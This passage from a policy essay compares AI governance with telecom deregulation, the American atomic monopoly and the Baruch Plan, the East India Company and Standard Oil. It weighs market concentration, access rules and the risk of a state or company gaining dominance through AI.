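Most of the consolidation happened before 2002. A tenth of the stations understates the big groups' reach, because they owned many popular ones. The top four companies had 48 percent of listeners in 2005, according to *False Premises, False Promises* (DiCola 2006), a study for a musicians' advocacy group. The price of radio advertising nearly doubled over the period, while consumer prices rose 29 percent. The advertising boom of the late 1990s probably caused some of that increase.

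Radio listeners did better than advertisers. The number of formats in a typical market held steady, though stations with different format labels can play many of the same songs. *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation* found that the number of formats rose slightly nationwide and that revenue grew strongly.

Radio supports Wheeler's account, but it is a better guide to relaxing merger rules than to repealing a safety test.

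#### AT&T

The Bells began merging soon after the act passed. In 1997 AT&T proposed merging with one of them, Southwestern Bell, but dropped the plan after the FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, called it "unthinkable". In 2005 Southwestern Bell bought what was left of AT&T for about a tenth of the earlier price and took its name. Hundt tells the story in *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026), a collection of essays by former officials and scholars. Four of the seven Bells are now part of AT&T, and two are part of Verizon.

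The new AT&T is much less powerful than the old monopoly. A customer can switch to Verizon or T-Mobile, and often to a cable company for home internet. In the same collection, the economist John Mayo notes that communications prices have fallen substantially since 1996 and companies have invested more than $2 trillion. An executive at MetTel, a smaller carrier, said in Fierce Network's *Telecom Act at 30* (2026) that the act had "most certainly" lowered prices but competition had been hard to sustain.

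Hundt says the FCC urged the Justice Department to limit the Bells' mergers but could not persuade it. Permissive merger policy therefore contributed as much to AT&T's return as the act did.

#### The platforms

Google handled about 80 percent of American search queries in 2009 and almost 90 percent in 2020, according to the federal judge who ruled in 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. Hundt cites a Pew survey in which 84 percent of American adults used Google's YouTube, 71 percent used Facebook and 50 percent used Instagram, which Meta also owns. No other platform reached 40 percent. These figures measure reach, and many people use several platforms. In 2025 another judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly in social networking, because it now competes with YouTube and TikTok. TikTok's success shows that a newcomer could still enter the market, though it had ByteDance's money.

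Hundt admits that he and his colleagues expected cheap online publishing to keep competition alive. They overlooked Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users:

*V = n².*

Suppose two separate networks have 60 million and 40 million users. Under Metcalfe's law, their values are in the ratio of 3,600 to 1,600, so the larger one has 60 percent of the users but 69 percent of the value. New users prefer it, and its lead grows. If the two networks have to connect with each other, every user can reach all 100 million people through either company, and the larger one loses this advantage. Metcalfe's law exaggerates the effect, since most people want to reach only a few hundred others, but it explains how a market can become concentrated without any change in regulation. American law requires telephone companies, but not social networks,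 to connect with one another.

### What else could explain the results

The newcomers' freedom depended partly on rules that restricted the old monopolies. Hundt says the FCC let people use their local telephone lines for internet calls without the Bells charging extra. As many as 5,000 local internet providers sprang up. If the Bells had been free to charge extra for those calls, they could have made the internet expensive or kept much of the profit.

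Mobile phones followed a similar pattern. The FCC capped how much of the radio spectrum one company could buy, so that every area would have at least five new licensees. It also set the price of connecting a mobile call to a landline at about a tenth of a cent a minute. A new mobile company with few customers could then offer calls to almost every home in the country. The term "permissionless innovation" describes how the government treated the newcomers, but not its regulation of the companies they depended on.

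Other access rules achieved less. AT&T and the other long-distance companies never became serious local rivals by renting pieces of the Bells' networks. Lasting competition came from cable and mobile companies, which had their own networks. Simple duties to connect on equal terms worked well, while a formula for the price of each part of a network mostly led to lawsuits. This limited conclusion fits the evidence better than that of Mark Jamison, the collection's editor, who concludes that officials can't design competition in advance.

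Fiber-optic cables and cheap microprocessors would have changed communications under almost any law, and Mayo concedes that this makes the act's effects hard to isolate. The government had helped pay for the early internet, as the 1997 framework acknowledged. American startups also had a large home market and plenty of venture capital, two of the advantages that Anu Bradford thinks Europe lacked.

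A comparison with Europe also makes Section 230 look less decisive. Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at a laboratory in Switzerland, and in 2000 the European Union gave websites a similar liability shield. The American shield was stronger, because a European site could lose its protection if it ignored a notice about illegal content, but the difference seems too small to explain why nearly all the internet giants are American.

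Section 230's effect on concentration is also uncertain. Laura MacCleery, a consumer advocate, writes that it helped create "a nearly untouchable technology sector" (MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*), and Hundt wishes Congress had repealed it. But a small forum needs the protection more than Meta does, because a single lawsuit could bankrupt the forum. Repeal might reduce harm to users but also leave them with fewer platforms to choose from.

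### Where AI resembles the telephone network

The analogy is strongest on control of essential inputs. A long-distance company in 1996 could not reach a customer without the local Bell company's line, and an AI startup today cannot serve customers without chips, cloud computing and usually somebody else's model. Wheeler expects the owners of those inputs to move into applications as models become cheaper, just as telephone companies began bundling video and broadband when calls became cheap. The owners would then compete with their own customers and have a reason to give them worse terms.

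Wheeler therefore proposes regulation in two steps. An independent agency would first require fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access to computing power and models. The same duty would cover distribution, so that customers could move between services and companies could not use default settings or bundles to shut out rival applications. The agency would then oversee safety audits, civil rights and consumer protection. Wheeler puts access first because outsiders need to test a system in order to audit it.

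Thierer's own reasoning gives some support to this proposal. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) argues for one national policy partly because AI has "strong economies of scale and network effects". If AI does have these features, it will tend toward concentration even in a free market.

Equal access to computing power would be harder to arrange than equal access to a telephone line. An internet call in 1996 used a line that was idle most of the day, so carrying it cost the Bell very little. A chip can't train its owner's model while it is training a rival's. When chips are scarce, an equal-treatment rule also has to specify who waits. An agency could forbid Microsoft to charge OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI for the same service. But if it tried to calculate the right hourly price for every kind of chip, it would probably repeat the FCC's experience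 with pricing network parts.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The 1997 framework praised the internet because entrepreneurs could start businesses "with smaller up-front investment requirements". Google raised $25 million in its first big round of venture capital in 1999. OpenAI's commitment for compute in 2026 alone is about 2,000 times as much. Thierer asks legislators to think of an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage. That person may well build a successful AI application, but won't be able to afford to train a frontier model, however light the rules are.

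Permissionless innovation also assumes that courts and regulators can deal with harm after it happens. This works tolerably well for a fraudulent online shop, which the authorities can close and force to compensate its victims, but badly for a model that helps someone start an epidemic, because no company could compensate the victims and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Thierer seems to recognize the difference. In his 2025 testimony, he said he wanted federal technical agencies to oversee the safety and security of frontier models, and suggested that Congress could give them more authority and money.

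Wheeler's sequence has a related weakness, because opening access to a powerful model before anyone has tested it could spread its dangers along with its benefits. He makes access subject to national security and safety protections, but an agency would need to test the model to know which protections it required, so at least part of his second step has to come first for frontier models.

Section 230 is an imperfect precedent for AI too. It covers information "provided by another information content provider", but a chatbot composes its own answers. The Cato Institute (2026) wants to preserve a liability framework that protects speech as generative AI develops. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that courts had not settled whether Section 230 applies to generative AI. It said a likely early test of AI companies' liability was a suit by the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide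 after using ChatGPT.

The military value of AI changes the international side of the analogy most. In the 1990s American officials wanted every country to adopt the new technology, preferably from American companies. They negotiated a telecommunications agreement among 69 countries and helped the chip designer Qualcomm enter the Chinese market. Under that policy it was a success when a foreign customer caught up, but the United States now treats a Chinese customer for advanced AI chips who catches up as a threat. The nearest equivalent in the 1990s was strong encryption. The government restricted its export for most of the decade because of its military uses, while telling other countries not to regulate the internet.

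## The analogies with the atomic monopoly and the East India Company

People who write about AI usually cite two precedents for dominance over whole countries, as opposed to the market dominance of the telephone companies and internet platforms. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the East India Company, a British trading company, conquered and governed much of India from the 1750s.

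### Who uses the analogies

Those who want the United States to win the AI race and those who want to call it off both cite the atomic monopoly as a precedent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that only American leadership could bring about an agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that although the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence for four years, the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever.

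Others use the atomic case to argue about rules for AI. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) calls for clear federal regulation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use that history as a warning about what won't work.

The East India Company analogy appeals mainly to critics of large technology companies. In *The AI Raj*, an essay reposted by The Jackpot, the political scientist Allison Stanger argues that AI companies are taking over the work of governments as the Company did, but in months instead of centuries. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons when he writes about countries, and he also cites the East India Company and America's Gilded Age as examples of companies capturing the state or coming to resemble one.

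### Four years alone with the bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949. American planes detected the radioactivity, and President Truman announced the test on September 23 in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949). The American monopoly had lasted four years and six weeks, much less than most American officials expected.

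| Forecaster | Expected end of the monopoly |
|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, American science officials, September 1944 | Within four years |
| Bertrand Russell, British philosopher, November 1945 | "Within a few years" |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | 1965 at the earliest |
| "Pincher" war plan of the American military | Probably 1956 |
| CIA, 1948 and 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

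The table draws on the National Security Archive, Lackey's *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (1984), and Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Officials believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry. In 1948 Groves described the contest as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

Using the bomb sped up the Soviet program, because Stalin responded by ordering a crash effort in August 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed its secrets to Moscow. The American government also published a semi-technical history of the project, the Smyth Report, days after Hiroshima, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves, who was otherwise obsessed with secrecy, had supported publication. He removed a reference to an unexpected reactor problem from the second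 edition, and Soviet officials noticed the deletion when they compared the two editions. Even with this information, one historian estimates, the Soviet program cost more than the American one, whereas a company that copies a leading AI model usually spends far less than the leader did.

#### What the monopoly was worth

The bomb let the United States send most of its soldiers home and still keep a deterrent against the larger Soviet army in Europe. It was less useful in negotiations. Secretary of State James Byrnes began as a hawk on atomic matters but turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage over the Soviets. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that summer, while the American monopoly was still intact. The bomb may have prevented something worse, such as an invasion of Western Europe, but nobody can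 show that it did.

The bomb was of limited value partly because the United States had so few. According to figures Lackey cites, it had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. It also had trouble delivering them. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the strategic bomber force failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. If half the bombers had failed to take off in a real war, a raid with all fifty bombs would have delivered at most twenty-five. A 1949 military study concluded that even a hundred accurate hits would not stop the Soviet army from moving west.

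Several American generals and journalists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the government didn't: the public was tired of war, planners didn't know where the Soviet atomic plants were, and an attack would probably have led to a Soviet occupation of much of Europe. Overconfidence also helped to keep the peace, because many officials were so sure the American lead would last that they opposed even a program to detect Soviet tests. An AI leader that overestimates its lead might be similarly relaxed, but one that learns its lead is about to end could be more dangerous.

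#### A government program

The atomic monopoly is no precedent for deregulation, because few industries in American history have been less free. The government paid for the wartime project and hired private companies to run its plants. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, then put the technology under a civilian commission. The government owned the material for bombs and nearly all the plants that could make it, and the act restricted the sharing of atomic information even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

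This history shows that a country can take a technological lead under total state control, but not that such control would suit AI. The government was the only customer for the bomb, whereas AI has thousands of commercial uses and private companies already develop it.

### Russell's ultimatum

Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, wanted the West to use the American atomic monopoly before it ended. He feared that once both sides had atomic bombs they would eventually destroy civilization, and he thought only a world government with its own armed force could prevent this. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation of nations that would press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after being given time to consider, the confederation would have grounds for war.

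In December 1947 he suggested telling Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you", and said he expected it to give in. By May 1948 he still endorsed the threat, but wrote in a private letter, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war".

Scholars disagree about how to describe Russell's proposals. Perkins (1994) points out in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that his public proposals were conditional, and that until 1948 he thought the threat of war would probably work. Blitz (2002) likewise argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that the threat was meant to prevent war. Lackey thinks the condition made little difference, because Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that it would have given up only its right to arm itself and make war, and could have remained socialist. Even that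 was a great deal to ask of a country that had just survived an invasion.

The moral dispute is less important for AI than the reasoning, which depends on estimates of cost and probability. If *p* is the chance that the rival gives in and *q* is the chance of a later war if nobody makes the threat, the threat is better when

*(1 − p) × cost of war now < q × cost of war later.*

Suppose *p* is 60 percent, *q* is 50 percent and a later war would be five times as bad as an early one. If the harm of an early war is set at 1, the expected harm is 0.4 from Russell's threat and 2.5 from waiting, so the threat looks far better. But Russell assumed that an early war would be short. Given how few bombs the United States could deliver, it might have been as long and terrible as the later one. If both wars are set at 1, the expected harms are 0.4 and 0.5, and the threat becomes the worse choice if *p*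 falls below 50 percent. Russell seems to have thought it had by May 1948.

Russell could not have known this, because the size of the stockpile was secret. When someone at a London meeting in November 1948 asked why he expected a quick victory, he said that people who knew had told him so. A government considering an ultimatum based on superior AI would likewise rely on a few insiders' judgment of an untried weapon, and those insiders might have built it.

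Albert Einstein shared Russell's goal but proposed a different method. He would have invited the Soviet Union to join a world government and, if it refused, formed one without it and let it join later. For AI, Amodei similarly proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and benefits among its members, keep chips from adversaries, and admit other countries as they accept its standards. Unlike Russell's confederation, it wouldn't declare war on countries that stayed out, though they might see being denied chips as an attack on their future.

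### The Baruch Plan

The American government tried to turn its atomic monopoly into a permanent system of international control. In March 1946 a group of experts that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had chosen largely because Congress would accept him, revised the plan and presented it to the United Nations in June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different plan.

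| | Experts' report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of control | International authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | Authority runs dangerous plants, and licenses or inspects the rest | Countries promise not to make or use bombs |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months |
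| If a country cheats | Plants spread among countries, so that none gains too much | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Punishment under national law, with the Security Council veto intact |

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium and facilities first, while the United States kept its bombs and could still withdraw. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to give up both immediately. Gromyko's plan had the opposite problem, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

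Inspection was a deeper problem because inspectors with enough access to reassure the Americans would also have found the targets that American bombers needed. Better diplomacy could have fixed the order of the steps but probably not the problem with inspection.

Neither government wanted an agreement enough to take such risks. Many American officials were confident that the United States would stay ahead, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Gromyko said forty years later he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

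The two sides argued at length about the veto. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, since the real penalty for breaking such a treaty would be war, which no vote could prevent. On December 30, 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted the Baruch Plan 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council, and the plan had failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy.

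The American atomic monopoly is the closest historical test of the promise that a country can win the race first and write the rules afterwards. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs and still couldn't persuade the Soviet Union to accept its rules. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The treaty that limited the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give its owner much more leverage than fifty bombs gave the United States. If so, the leading country might be able to impose an agreement, but the other countries would live under its dominance.

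### A trading company becomes a government

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For its first century and a half it mostly traded, though it also hired soldiers to protect its posts and acquired the right to mint coins. It then won two battles in northeastern India, at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764. In 1765 the defeated Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where about 20 million people lived.

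The Company used taxes from the people it had conquered to pay soldiers, who then conquered more taxpayers. Its army eventually had about 260,000 men, roughly twice as many as Britain's own, and its soldiers swore their oath to the Company and not the Crown, according to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026). The Company also ran courts, and it had unilateral dominance in much of India, where people could not vote it out, sue it effectively or take their business elsewhere.

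#### How Parliament took control

Despite its conquests, the Company had to ask the British government for a loan in 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a financial crisis in London. Parliament used the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and council for Bengal, set up a royal court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their correspondence on political and military affairs. The act divided authority badly, and the new council spent years fighting with the governor-general.

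The India Act of 1784 worked better. It created a Board of Control, appointed by the Crown, that could direct the Company's political, military and tax decisions. The Company kept its trade and the right to fill most jobs. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, both times when its charter came up for renewal.

In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied, starting a rebellion across northern India. Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown the next year, and the Company closed in 1874. The historian William Dalrymple writes that the government feared the Company's greed would cost Britain the colony. Common Dreams reports his comparison of the Company with technology companies.

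Parliament passed its first serious law on the Company eight years after the tax grant of 1765, gained real control of policy after nineteen years and ended Company rule after ninety-three. Much of the army's growth came after 1784, when ministers could already direct how the Company used it, so Parliament had solved the problem of a private company making war on its own account. But a government can recover control of a company without giving any power back to the people the company dominates. Indians went from Company rule to direct British rule, and did not govern themselves until 1947.

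Parliament had unusually good leverage over the East India Company because the directors lived in London, the Company relied on the Royal Navy, and its charter expired unless Parliament renewed it. An AI company has no such charter, so a legislature has to start a political conflict to change the company's powers, while Parliament could wait for a renewal date. But East India Company shareholders and retired officials sat in Parliament, where they could slow reform.

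The East India Company began with a legal monopoly rather than through free competition, and its worst abuses came when it exercised the powers of a government with almost no supervision. Its history is therefore a better warning against giving public powers to a company than against repealing a product rule.

### Standard Oil

Standard Oil is a milder example of correction, from the Gilded Age. John D. Rockefeller's company controlled about 90 percent of American oil refining by around 1880. The federal government sued it under the Sherman Act in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split it into 34 parts.

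The courts took about thirty years to break up Standard Oil, and competitors had begun to erode its dominance before then. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere helped reduce its share of refining to roughly 65 percent by 1911. Rockefeller became richer after the break-up because his shares in all the successor companies rose in value. Standard Oil bought political influence, but it had no army and needed courts to enforce its contracts, so it could not ignore a judge who ruled against it.

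### How the cases compare with AI

| | Atomic monopoly | East India Company | Standard Oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of diffusion | Four years to the first rival | Indian states copied European armies over decades | Rivals gained ground over about thirty years | Months to the nearest rival |
| Visibility of the asset | Tests detectable, plants easier to hide | Army obvious in India, but news took months to reach London | Refineries obvious, secret deals with railroads less so | Data centers obvious, unreleased models hidden |
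| Dependence on people | Scientists, aircrews and soldiers | Mostly Indian soldiers, plus clerks and bankers | Workers, railroads and customers | Still high, but could fall |
| State's power over the firm | Complete, since the state owned the program | Weak before 1773, strong after 1784 | Strong once the government chose to sue | Strong, unless the state depends on one supplier |

AI spreads much faster than the bomb did, which suggests that a lead in AI would be worth less. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing modern marines, but the leading Chinese models are only months behind. However, Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons have a natural ceiling. Once a country can retaliate after being attacked, more bombs add little, so the Soviet Union could cancel most of the American advantage without matching the American arsenal. AI has no obvious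 ceiling, so a follower that stays six months behind might never be safe.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage requires both abrupt progress and the power to overcome a rival's deterrent. The atomic bomb met the first condition in 1945, but the United States had too few bombs to overcome the Soviet army.

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, reactors and radiation. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks a similar international system could suit AI if dangerous systems need large resources and physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Today's largest data centers fit that description fairly well. But someone who copies a trained model needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who stole a bomb design still needed a huge factory. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and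 Kahn (2025) argue that the nuclear comparison distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

The older cases are most reassuring because they show that rulers needed human cooperation, which is also what AI could change most. An American president who wanted to rule the Soviet Union would have needed millions of soldiers to occupy it. The East India Company fell after its own soldiers turned on it. If machines could replace soldiers and officials, a future ruler might not need so many people or risk their revolt.

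*Could a company overpower nations* describes how a state could come to rely wholly on one company's AI. The Week's *From East India Company to Big Tech* (2025) describes technology companies as instruments of American power, as the East India Company once was for the Crown. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic fits The Week's description better. But the relationship between a company and a state can change. The East India Company was nearly independent in Bengal in 1765 but largely an arm of the British state fifty years later.

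The atomic monopoly shows only that a four-year technological lead does not automatically give a country control over another great power. A lead in AI could still give such control, because the monopoly is a single case and AI might help design better AI, which the bomb couldn't do for bombs. The case is also little reason to think weaker countries would be safe, since they had no army like the Soviet Union's to protect them.

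The East India Company came to rule millions of people, but it did so where local states were divided and its own government was months away by ship. An AI company is more likely to gain such power over a small country that depends on its services than over the United States, which can tax it, sue it and seize its data centers. Standard Oil is the best precedent for an AI company that dominates its home market, and effective legal action against it took three decades even though anyone could see its refineries.
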